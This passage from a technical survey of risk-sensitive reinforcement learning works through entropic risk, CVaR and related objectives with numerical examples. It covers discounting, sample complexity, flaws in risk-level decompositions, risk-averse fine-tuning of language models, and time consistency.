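| 4th | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 5th | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 10th | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

At β = 1, an 80% chance of winning is worth at most log 5, or about 1.6, however large the prize, because the 20% chance of getting nothing dominates the expectation. The player is better off taking the payment. By the fifth lottery the player is less risk-averse, and paying for the better odds becomes worthwhile. The policy that switches at that point has a value of 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best policy that never changes, which is to pay every time.

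The agent has to keep track of time to follow the optimal policy. If it solves the problem again before each lottery with β = 1, it takes the payment every time. Under the original objective, that behavior is worth only 15.6, less than paying every time.

Bäuerle and colleagues prove that if the numbers of states and actions are finite, some optimal policy is constant from a certain step onward. For any two stationary policies (policies that ignore the step), the difference between their values is an analytic function of β, so it cannot change sign infinitely often near β = 0. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so one of them is the best for all sufficiently small β, and Bäuerle and colleagues also show that no time-dependent policy does better for those β. Since βγᵗ shrinks toward 0, it eventually enters this range. With infinitely many states, the optimal policy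 may never become constant.

The policy the agent settles on also maximizes the mean. If several policies tie on the mean, it is the one with the lowest second moment, then the highest third moment, and so on. Risk aversion thus affects the early steps, and later only breaks ties.

Discounting does keep the objective finite when rewards are bounded, and it limits how far ahead the agent must compute. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, n steps of backward computation give the optimal value to within 2γⁿR/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and R = 7, this error bound is about 0.01 after 200 steps.

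### Keeping the risk parameter fixed

Stationary policies are easier to learn and deploy. In 1975, Evan Porteus studied a recursion that keeps β the same at every step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γρ_β(V(S′)) }.

Each application of the right-hand side multiplies the distance between two candidate value functions by at most γ, so the equation has a unique solution for every β, and a stationary policy attains it. However, V is now a nested risk objective, which applies the risk measure again at each step, rather than the entropic risk of the discounted return.

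*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how cautious this objective can make an agent. A safe action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that gives −10 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximizes the mean takes the risky action, which is worth 0.917, compared with 0.826 for taking the safe action once and the risky one afterward. With β = 0.1 in Porteus's recursion, the risky action is worth −47.6 and the agent always takes the safe one.

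An agent that maximizes the entropic risk of the whole discounted return, with the same parameter of 0.1 on the first transition, plays safe for 38 steps and then starts taking the risk. This policy has a value of about 0.009, compared with 0 for always playing safe, so a stationary policy loses very little. But in the lottery, the best stationary policy loses 1.4 out of 22.8.

One version of the paper by Thoppe and colleagues includes a theorem that the two objectives agree for every stationary policy, which cannot be right in general. Suppose the first transition is certain and only the second is random. Porteus's recursion evaluates the second transition at β, but the whole-return objective, matched to the recursion on the first transition, evaluates it at βγ. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up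 that shares three authors with the earlier paper, treats Porteus's objective as a surrogate that can rank stationary policies differently from the original objective.

The follow-up also bounds the discrepancy for problems with nonnegative rewards in which every stationary policy eventually reaches a final state. On the scale of E[exp(−(β/γ)Z)], the optimal values of the two objectives over stationary policies differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K is an upper bound on the expected number of steps to the end. This expectation lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is useful only if episodes are short relative to 1/(1 − γ). For K = 20, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.99 but 2 at γ = 0.9, which is larger than any possible difference.

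Entropic risk also makes it harder to learn from experience. In ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation in the Bellman equation. With entropic risk, the equation contains the logarithm of an expectation, and the logarithm of one sample is a biased estimate of it. Thoppe and colleagues propose two algorithms. One tracks the expectation with a quickly updated average and uses its logarithm in a slower update of the values. The other learns the exponentiated values directly and takes logarithms only at the end.

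Naskar and colleagues prove that the error of both algorithms falls roughly as 1/√n after n updates, as long as the behavior policy that collects the data keeps visiting every state and action. They also tested the algorithms on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. At β = 10, both learned routes farther from the cliff. At β = 0.0001, the one-average-free algorithm behaved much like ordinary Q-learning, which took the short route beside the cliff.

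### Dropping the discount

Without a discount factor, β stays constant and the exponential Bellman equation holds unchanged. But if episodes have no fixed length, the sum of rewards may be infinite. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) therefore assumes that the expected number of steps before the episode ends is finite under every stationary policy. If the optimal entropic risk is also finite, some stationary policy attains it. Earlier results required rewards to be all positive or all negative, but this result allows both.

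The second condition matters because entropic risk can be infinitely bad even when the mean is modest. Suppose each step costs 1 and the episode continues with probability 0.9. The expected return is −10. The probability of a long episode falls by a factor of 0.9 per step, while its exponential weight grows by a factor of e^β, so

E[exp(−βZ)] = 0.1e^β / (1 − 0.9e^β), provided that 0.9e^β < 1.

At β = 0.05 the entropic risk is −13.4, and at β = 0.1 it is −30.3. Above β = log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, it is −∞. Similarly, with many states, Su and colleagues prove that a stationary policy can have a finite value only if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries p(s′ | s)exp(−βr) is below 1.

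This example also shows that a discount factor is not a substitute for random termination when the objective is entropic risk. Discounting by 0.9 gives the same mean return as a 10% chance of stopping at each step. But if the process runs forever with a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is always −10, so its entropic risk is −10 at every β. An engineer who uses γ to model episodes that might end at any time would therefore miss all the risk that comes from their length.

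EVaR, the highest lower bound on a quantile that entropic risk provides, inherits the stationary solution. The order of two maximizations does not matter, so

max over π of EVaR_α(Z) = sup over β > 0 of { max over π of ρ_β(Z) − (1/β) log(1/α) }.

An algorithm can solve the entropic problem for many values of β and keep the best result. This excludes any β that makes the objective −∞. The same method works with discounting, but the resulting policy depends on the time step.

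Su and colleagues adapt the standard methods of value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming to this problem, but they have no practical way to find the finite-value policy that policy iteration has to start from. All three methods require the transition probabilities. For when these are unknown, *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) gives Q-learning algorithms for entropic risk and EVaR and proves that they converge to the optimal values. The usual proof requires each update to shrink the error by a fixed factor, which may not happen without discounting. Su instead uses monotonicity, which means that raising the estimated values of later states never lowers the updated value of an earlier one.

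### How much data learning takes

Rare events can dominate entropic risk, so learning it can take many episodes. Suppose a policy's return is 10, or 0 if it fails. With β = 1 and a failure probability of e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 22,000), the possibility of failure lowers the mean by less than 0.001 but lowers the entropic risk from 10 to 9.3. A learner would typically need tens of thousands of episodes to see one failure.

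Bounds on sample complexity, the amount of data that learning requires, reflect this. Mortensen and Talebi studied Porteus's recursive objective for an agent with a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they showed that estimating the optimal values to within ε takes at least on the order of

(SA/(ε²β²)) e^(β/(1−γ))

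samples in the worst case. Their upper bound had twice this exponent. In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues analyzed the same algorithm more tightly and removed the factor of two, leaving a gap of only 1/(1 − γ)² between the bounds. The upper bound for finding a near-optimal policy has an additional factor of S or 1/(1 − γ)², whichever is smaller.

*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) instead studies the entropic risk of the whole return in undiscounted episodes of H steps. The agent has no simulator and must play complete episodes. The table compares the results for small ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. In the last row, G is the largest return possible in one episode, and βG is not small.

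| Objective | Worst-case lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted mean | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) |
| Recursive entropic risk, discounted | (SA/(ε²β²)) e^(β/(1−γ)) | (SA/(ε²β²(1 − γ)²)) e^(β/(1−γ)) |
| Entropic risk of the whole return, undiscounted | (SAH/(ε²β²)) e^(βG) | (SAH/(ε²β²)) e^(βG) |

At β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the exponential factor e^(β/(1−γ)) is about 22,000. Raising γ to 0.95 increases it to about 485 million, while the bound for the mean grows only eightfold. At β = 0.1, the same increase in γ raises the factor only from 2.7 to 7.4, so mild risk aversion may add little to the bound.

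The full lower bound of Essakine and Vernade contains (e^(βG) − 1)²/(β²e^(βG)), which approaches G² as β approaches 0. The bound then agrees with the one for the mean, so the division by β² does not mean that learning becomes impossible.

If an episode has 100 steps but the only reward is a 1 at the goal, using G instead of the number of steps makes the exponential factor e^β rather than e^(100β).

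Without discounting, the tower property makes the recursive objective identical to the entropic risk of the whole return. With discounting they differ, and the bounds for the recursive objective do not determine how much data the whole-return objective needs. The whole-return objective could need less data because its risk parameter shrinks over time. Essakine and Vernade compare their result with the discounted one by treating 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps, but this only matches the lengths of the problems, and their objectives still differ.

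A fixed dataset brings a further cost. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, study an agent that cannot collect new data. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from the rewards of state–action pairs with little data. The sample requirement grows with

e^(β/(1−γ)) + e^(−β/(1−γ)) − 2,

multiplied by a coefficient that is large if the dataset rarely includes what the optimal policy would do. Their lower bound contains the same two factors, so in the worst case no algorithm can avoid either cost.

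### Choosing β

The exponent βZ has to be a pure number, so the meaning of β depends on the units of reward. The sample bounds, for example, assume rewards of at most 1 per step. If rewards go up to 100 per step, β = 0.01 corresponds to β = 1 in those formulas.

One way to set β is to ask about a simple gamble. Let x be the largest amount for which the designer would accept a fair coin toss that wins x or loses x/2. At that point the toss has an entropic risk of 0:

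½e^(−βx) + ½e^(βx/2) = 1,

which gives β ≈ 0.96/x. A designer who would go up to x = 100 should use β ≈ 0.0096, and the agent in the running example then takes the risky action. For a designer who stops at x = 50, β is about 0.019 and the agent plays safe. With discounting, this β applies to gambles at the start of the episode, so the designer should express later amounts in their discounted value.

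Su and colleagues recommend EVaR because they consider β hard to interpret. With EVaR, the designer chooses a unitless level α, and the optimization finds β. If all rewards become 100 times larger, the best β becomes 100 times smaller and the optimal policy stays the same.

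## Maximizing the CVaR of the whole return

An agent can maximize entropic risk by working backward through the original states. For CVaR, this procedure can pick the worse policy, so the agent needs extra information. Giving it the reward collected so far produces correct answers. Many papers instead use a risk level that changes during the episode, which can produce a value that no policy achieves.

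### When past rewards matter

Suppose a coin toss first pays the agent 0 or 100. Either way, the agent then chooses, as in state 1 of the running example, between the safe action, which pays 0, and the risky one, which pays −50 or 100. If the agent remembers the toss, it has four policies.

| After 0 | After 100 | Returns (probabilities) | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 (0.5), 100 (0.5) | 50 | 0 |
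| Safe | Risky | 0 (0.5), 50 (0.2), 200 (0.3) | 70 | 0 |
| Risky | Risky | −50 (0.2), 50 (0.2), 100 (0.3), 200 (0.3) | 90 | 20 |
| Risky | Safe | −50 (0.2), 100 (0.8) | 70 | 40 |

The best policy at α = 0.5 gambles after a 0 and plays safe after 100. After a 0, playing safe leaves a return of 0, which is already in the worst half, and the gamble has a higher average. After 100, a loss would put the return in the worst half, while a win would lie outside it and so would not raise the CVaR. An agent that does not remember the toss can reach a CVaR of at most 20, even if it randomizes.

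In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) describe this as a general feature of such objectives, with the agent becoming more cautious after a run of good luck.

### Fixing a threshold

In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a method that finds the best policy of this kind. It starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which expresses CVaR as a maximum over a threshold z. Maximizing over policies adds a second maximum, and two maxima can trade places:

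max over π of CVaR_α(Z) = max over z of { z − (1/α) min over π of E[(z − Z)₊] }.

For a fixed z, the inner problem is to minimize the expected shortfall below z. This is an ordinary expectation, so dynamic programming works once the state includes the gap c between the threshold and the reward collected so far. The gap starts at z and falls by r whenever the agent receives a reward r. If U_h(s, c) is the smallest achievable expected shortfall from step h, then

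U_h(s, c) = min over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) U_{h+1}(s′, c − r),

and after the last step U equals c₊, whatever gap remains.

Suppose z = 100 in the coin-toss example. After a 0, the gap is 100. The safe action leaves a shortfall of 100, and the risky one leaves an average shortfall of 60, since it leaves 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. After 100, the gap is 0, so the safe action leaves no shortfall and the risky one leaves 20 on average. The agent therefore takes the risky action only after a 0. The expected shortfall is 0.5 × 60 = 30, and the formula gives 100 − 30/0.5 = 40.

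The outer step repeats this for other thresholds:

| Threshold z | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the formula, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

For any single policy the formula is concave in z, but the best policy changes with z, and the maximum of several concave functions need not be concave. Here the value stays at 0 until z reaches about 33, because playing safe after a 0 is still best until then, and then it rises. A local search starting at z = 10 would find no improvement, so the algorithm has to search the whole range of thresholds.

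With discounting, the gap becomes (c − r)/γ after each step. Dividing by γ rescales every shortfall by the same factor, so it doesn't change which action is best. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call the negative of this gap the agent's stock. They show that adding the stock to the state also solves other problems, such as keeping the return close to a target. They trained a single neural-network agent to finish the video game Pong with various scores, which they selected by setting the initial stock.

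Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, extend the two-stage idea to measures that use a different auxiliary variable instead of the threshold. These measures include variance and EVaR.

The drawback of tracking the gap is a larger state space. If an episode has 20 steps and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are at most 201 possible totals. With arbitrary rewards, the gap is continuous, and its range grows with the length of the episode.

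### Tracking a risk level instead

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed a more convenient extra variable, a risk level between 0 and 1. Their method uses a decomposition that Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had proved for CVaR.

To see how it works, consider the worst fraction α of all episodes, and suppose a share ζ_s of them passes through next state s. Those episodes have a total probability of αζ_s. Since all episodes through s have a total probability of p_s, the bad ones are the worst fraction αζ_s/p_s of the episodes through that state. CVaR therefore splits into the CVaRs of the next states, each at its own level:

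CVaR_α(Z) = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s CVaR_{αζ_s/p_s}(Z | s).

The shares ζ_s add up to 1, and none can exceed p_s/α. For the risky policy in the running example at α = 0.5, losses make up 40% of the worst half, so state 1 has a share of 0.4 and a level of 0.4. Its CVaR at that level is −50. State 2 has a share of 0.6 and a CVaR of 10. The weighted sum is −14, as before.

Chow and colleagues turned the decomposition into a Bellman equation by letting the agent choose the best action at every state s and level y. For rewards it reads

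V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over ξ of Σ p(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) },

where ξ(s′) is the share of next state s′ divided by its probability. The level is continuous, but because it is bounded, a program can compute V on a grid of levels and interpolate. They used this to plan paths on a map with thousands of states, and concluded that a single computation yields the optimal policy for every risk level and every starting state.

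They also applied the worst-case form of CVaR to the transition probabilities. An opponent may reweight these probabilities by factors whose product along any episode is at most 1/α. Because this limit covers the whole episode, the opponent cannot make the worst happen at every step.

Later papers built on the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

### A value of 4 that no policy achieves

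Hau and colleagues constructed the running example to show that the Bellman equation for risk levels is wrong. At α = 0.5, the share ζ of state 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, and the risk level in state 1 is also equal to ζ. The decomposition then gives two functions:

risky policy: 10 − 60ζ if ζ ≤ 0.4, and 90ζ − 50 if ζ > 0.4

safe policy: 10 − 10ζ

| ζ | Risky policy | Safe policy | Higher of the two |
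|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Minimum | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The CVaR of a policy is the minimum of its column, so the best achievable CVaR is 0, from the safe policy. The Bellman equation instead takes the higher entry in each row, shown in the last column, and then the minimum of those entries, which is 4. This is equivalent to letting the agent see ζ before choosing, so that it can act safely when ζ is small and gamble when ζ is large. A real agent has to choose one action in state 1 first, and ζ then takes the worst value for that action.

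In symbols, the method replaces a maximum of minima with a minimum of maxima:

max over π of min over ζ ≤ min over ζ of max over π.

In this example, the two sides are 0 and 4. A finer grid of risk levels wouldn't close this gap, because the calculation above uses no grid. The resulting policy can also be wrong. At ζ = 0.6, both actions in state 1 have a CVaR of 0, so the method treats them as equally good. If it breaks the tie in favor of the risky action, the actual CVaR is −14.

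The threshold method avoids the problem because it exchanges two maxima.

### What remains valid

With a fixed policy there is no maximum to exchange, so the decomposition gives the correct CVaR if the policy's actions don't depend on the running risk level. Godbout and Durand (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that it can fail when the actions do depend on that level, as they do in the policies this method produces.

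Suppose a policy gambles in state 1 when the level is above 0.6 and plays safe otherwise. Evaluating it with the recursion gives the last column of the table, and so a value of 4. But when the agent runs this policy from α = 0.5, it reaches state 1 with a level of 0.6 and plays safe, so the true CVaR is 0. The recursion could only give 0 by putting all the weight on state 1, but that would raise the level there to 1, where the policy gambles. The recursion therefore leaves out the true worst case. Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion never gives a value below the true CVaR. Errors of this type therefore always make a policy look safer than it is, which is dangerous in a safety-critical system.

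Godbout and Durand also prove that, in general, no single policy can be optimal for every risk level, whatever algorithm computes it. The running example shows the conflict. At α = 0.3 the safe policy is best. The worst 30% of its episodes all pass through state 1, which half of all episodes reach, so the level there is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At α = 0.8 the risky policy is best. Its worst 80% consists of all the losses, all the returns of 10, and returns of 100 with probability 0.1. State 1 accounts for 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 of this, so the level there is again 0.6. A single policy would have to both play safe and gamble in state 1 at the same level. Godbout and Durand's example has three actions. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in the same state, and each requires a different action there.

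They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest and describe the threshold method as limited to one level at a time. That limit applies to a single threshold, but one table of U for all gaps works for every α because α does not appear in the inner problem. Only the search over thresholds has to be repeated. In the coin-toss example, the same table gives a threshold of 100 at α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0 at α = 0.2, where the agent plays safe after a 0.

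For VaR, the risk-level method also finds optimal policies. The agent can divide the allowed probability α of falling below the threshold among the next states, giving state s a budget b_s such that Σ p_s b_s ≤ α:

VaR_α(Z) = sup over b of { min over s of VaR_{b_s}(Z | s) }.

At α = 0.2 in the running example, the agent can give state 1 a budget of 0.4 and state 2 a budget of 0. The risky action has a VaR of 100 at level 0.4, and state 2 always returns 10. The smaller of these, 10, is the best achievable VaR. Choosing the budgets and choosing the policy are both maximizations, so they can be done in either order.

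The decomposition that Ni and Lai proposed for EVaR has the most serious error. Hau and colleagues show that it is wrong even for a fixed policy. They give a corrected version, but it is valid only for evaluating a policy, not for optimizing one.

A correct recursion can still be slow. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, prove that computing the exact quantile of a fixed policy's return is PP-hard, even with two states and one action, so a fast general algorithm is very unlikely. The number of possible returns can double with every step, and the table of gaps in the threshold method can grow the same way. When the transition probabilities are also unknown, estimation errors can cause the jumps that make VaR unstable, so their learning algorithm plans with an average of the quantiles just below the target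 level.

### Learning from sampled episodes

In large problems, agents usually learn from sampled episodes, without a table of states. Policy-gradient methods describe the policy by adjustable parameters θ, such as neural network weights, and repeatedly change θ in a direction that improves the objective. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) developed this approach for CVaR. In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) derived gradients for objectives that combine CVaR with the mean, and proved that their algorithms converge to policies that are at least locally optimal.

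From a batch of B episodes with returns Z₁, …, Z_B and sample α-quantile q, the usual estimate of the gradient is

(1/(αB)) Σ (Zᵢ − q) ∇_θ log π_θ(actions in episode i),

where the sum covers only episodes with Zᵢ ≤ q. It follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. At the best threshold the slope in z is 0, so a small change in the policy affects CVaR only through the expected shortfall below q. The factor Zᵢ − q is never positive, which means that each update makes the actions of bad episodes less likely, in proportion to how bad they were.

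This uses data poorly, because at α = 0.05 only 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000 contribute to the update. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) identifies sample inefficiency as the approach's main difficulty, and notes that practitioners commonly apply the approach to policies that see only the current state. In the coin-toss example, no such policy can achieve a CVaR above 20, which is half of the best achievable value.

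Discarding good episodes can also stop learning altogether. Suppose an episode returns 1 if the agent completes a task and 0 if it fails, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The CVaR is 0 when p is at most 1 − α, and 1 − (1 − p)/α above that. At α = 0.1, it stays at 0 while the agent improves from 5% to 85% success. Every episode in the worst tenth is a failure with Zᵢ = q = 0, so the gradient is zero, and the successful episodes, which show how to do the task, are not in the sum. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, named this "blindness to success". A larger batch does not help, because the objective itself is constant over this range of p.

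Their remedy, CeSoR, starts training with a level near α = 1, where all episodes count, and gradually lowers it to the target. It also samples difficult conditions more often, so that a batch contains more of the relevant bad episodes, and reweights the episodes to correct for the oversampling. In their experiments, CeSoR reached a higher CVaR than a standard risk-averse method, needed fewer samples and eliminated the blindness. It requires some control over the training conditions, which is available in a simulator but not in a hospital. Greenberg and colleagues found the same weaknesses in a distributional method, to which CeSoR does not yet apply.

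*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but cuts returns above a cap C down to C. The agent then maximizes

E[min(Z, C)] = C − E[(C − Z)₊],

which is the inner problem of Bäuerle and Ott with C as the threshold. The paper proves that if C equals the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, maximizing the capped return also maximizes CVaR. That VaR is unknown at the start, so the method still has to find the right threshold. In the success-or-failure task, a cap of 1 restores the full learning signal, whereas a cap at the beginner's own quantile, which is 0, removes it.

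*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* adds gradients of the return's quantiles to the CVaR gradient. In test problems where risk-averse behavior can be verified, the addition greatly reduced the data needed and sometimes worked where other methods failed.

### Weighted averages of CVaRs

Another remedy is to change the objective so that good episodes count a little. A mixture of the mean and CVaR does this. It is a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. In the success-or-failure task, if the mean has a weight of one half, the objective rises with p at a slope of 0.5 even where CVaR is flat.

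*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) optimizes spectral measures with distributional reinforcement learning. A mixture of CVaRs has one threshold for each level, so the inner problem is to maximize the expectation of a concave function with several kinks. This function does not rescale neatly under discounting, so the state has to include the reward collected so far and the accumulated discount factor. The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current thresholds, along with an estimate of its return distribution, and moving the thresholds to the quantiles of that distribution.

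If the agent solves the inner problem exactly, no round lowers the objective, but the process may stop short of the best policy. In the coin-toss example at α = 0.5, if the threshold starts at 0, the agent plays safe after a 0. Half of all returns are then 0, so the lower median, the quantile Moghimi and Ku use, is also 0, and the threshold stays at 0. For CVaR alone, a search over all thresholds avoids this, but Moghimi and Ku consider it impractical when there are many thresholds.

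They tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with random wind. The table shows averages over training runs for their algorithm.

| Training objective | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27.4 | 10.2 | −8.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 22.3 | 3.4 | −13.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.2 | 31.7 | 14.2 | −2.9 |

The agents trained on CVaR at α = 0.2 did worse on that measure than the agents trained on the mean, and the mixture did best. Moghimi and Ku regard blindness to success as a particularly important reason for this. But the evidence is weak, because the CVaR figures in the last column have standard deviations of 15 to 21 across a few runs.

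In a simulated trading task, the results were steadier and CVaR training worked as intended. Compared with training on the mean, it raised CVaR at α = 0.2 from −1.36 to −0.21 but lowered the mean profit from 1.43 to 0.56. Training on the mixture of the two objectives gave a CVaR of −0.68 and a mean profit of 1.11. When an agent can learn from CVaR alone, adding the mean somewhat reduces protection against bad outcomes.

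Once the policy is fixed, Moghimi and Ku also make legitimate use of the risk-level decomposition to explain how cautious the agent has become. In one example, an objective with α = 0.4 becomes a level of 0.5 in the worse of two next states and 0.25 in the better one. Their actor-critic paper extends the optimization method to continuous actions and to fixed datasets.

### Fine-tuning language models

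Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes a response, a second model trained on human preferences scores it, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty for differing from the original model. A model with a high average score can still write occasional toxic responses, so CVaR is a natural alternative objective. CVaR is also easier to apply here than in most problems, because the state is all the text so far. That text determines the past rewards, so the agent doesn't need to record them separately.

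In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) generate a batch of responses to different prompts and update the model only on those with the lowest returns. To avoid blindness to success, they start from a model already fine-tuned on positive text and use the full batch for the first updates. They then reduce the share of responses they keep at a constant rate until it reaches α.

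They tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on continuing movie reviews in a positive tone and on continuing online comments and other texts without producing toxic language. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts, where higher is better.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
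| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

On the two toxicity tasks, the gain over ordinary RLHF is several times the standard deviation across three training runs. On movie reviews the standard deviation is much larger, 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. The risk-averse model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on real positive reviews also rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4. A single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J showed a smaller gain on reviews, from −1.51 to −1.11. These scores are averages over prompts chosen for being negative or toxic. They show that the risk-averse model handles difficult prompts better, but not that its return has a higher CVaR.

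The method of Chaudhary and colleagues fixes α during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that receives α as an input, so a user can choose the level after training. During training they sample α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A small additional network, trained together with the language model, predicts the CVaR threshold for each prompt and level. Another small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention weights, which adds about 1% to the number of parameters. The model keeps the initial α for the whole response, so Godbout and Durand's impossibility result does not apply.

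Liu and colleagues compute a CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues instead select the worst responses from the whole batch, so difficult prompts can fill the tail. This difference can change which policy is best. In the running example, the two states can stand for two prompts. At α = 0.7, the risky policy, which gambles on the hard prompt, has the higher average of the separate CVaRs (12.1, against 5 for the safe policy), but the safe policy has the higher CVaR of all returns together (2.9, against −7.1).

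Liu and colleagues mainly tested a 70-million-parameter Pythia model at levels not used in training. The table shows the CVaR of the scores on a harmlessness task and movie reviews.

| Model | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
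| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| No fine-tuning, level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The single conditioned model performs almost as well as separate models trained for each level, and stating the level in the prompt does not work as well as training. But on harmlessness, the model trained only at α = 0.1 is nearly as good at every level, so an adjustable α adds little. The clearest benefit is on movie reviews at α = 0.8, where the conditioned model scores 0.90 and the most cautious model scores 0.79. Even that gap is smaller than the standard deviation across five runs.

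To check the scoring models, Liu and colleagues used another language model to compare the responses for safety. On the harmlessness task, it rated the separately trained models' responses safer than the conditioned model's in 52% to 56% of comparisons. It rated the conditioned model's responses safer than those of the best of the five fixed-level models in 53% to 58%. Liu and colleagues did not collect human ratings, and they acknowledge that training against a learned score can produce superficial improvements.

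## Applying a risk measure once or at every step

A static objective applies a risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode, while a nested objective applies it at every step, to the value of what follows. The two give the same number for the mean and for undiscounted entropic risk, but for CVaR they can differ greatly and favor different policies.

### A plan abandoned halfway

In the coin-toss example, the agent receives 0 or 100 before choosing between the safe and the risky action. At α = 0.5, its best plan is to take the risky action after 0 and the safe action after 100. This plan has a CVaR of 40. Suppose the agent makes this plan but solves the problem again after the toss, applying CVaR at the same level to the totals that are still possible.

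| Toss | Original plan | CVaR if safe | CVaR if risky | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Risky | 0 | −20 | Safe |
| 100 | Safe | 100 | 80 | Safe |

After a 0, the agent abandons its plan. It now plays safe on both branches, so its CVaR measured at the start is 0 instead of 40.

The plan is to gamble after a 0 because, at the start, that whole branch belongs to the worst half of episodes. After the toss, the agent considers only the worst half of the branch it is on. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, proposes that whether a policy is optimal in a state should not depend on states that can no longer occur, a condition the original plan does not meet.

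Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, separate two properties that many authors call time consistency. An optimal policy is time consistent if, at every later stage, the rest of it is still optimal for that stage's objective, so time consistency depends on which later objectives the agent uses. In the table, the later objective is the same CVaR.

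A family of risk measures, one for each stage, can also be time consistent. This means that if one return is at least as good as another in every situation that can arise later, it is at least as good now. CVaR at α = 0.7 violates this in the running example. The risky policy is better in state 1 and equally good in state 2, yet before the start it has the lower CVaR (−7.1, compared with 2.9). An agent that knows it will choose again in state 1 can expect to take the risky action there, so before the start it would give up as much as 10 units of return to have that action removed.

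A consistent family of risk measures makes the optimal policy consistent if there is only one optimal policy. If several policies tie, some of them may not be consistent. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2016) shows this with a small tree. The process moves to one of two equally likely states, and the agent then chooses a number x from 1 to 2. The reward is −x in the first state and −4x in the second. If the objective is the worst case, choosing 1 in both states is optimal and gives −4. Choosing 2 in the first state and 1 in the second also gives −4, because the worst case is still in the second state, so this policy is optimal too. But once the agent is in the first state, choosing 2 is no longer optimal, because it gives −2 and choosing 1 gives −1.

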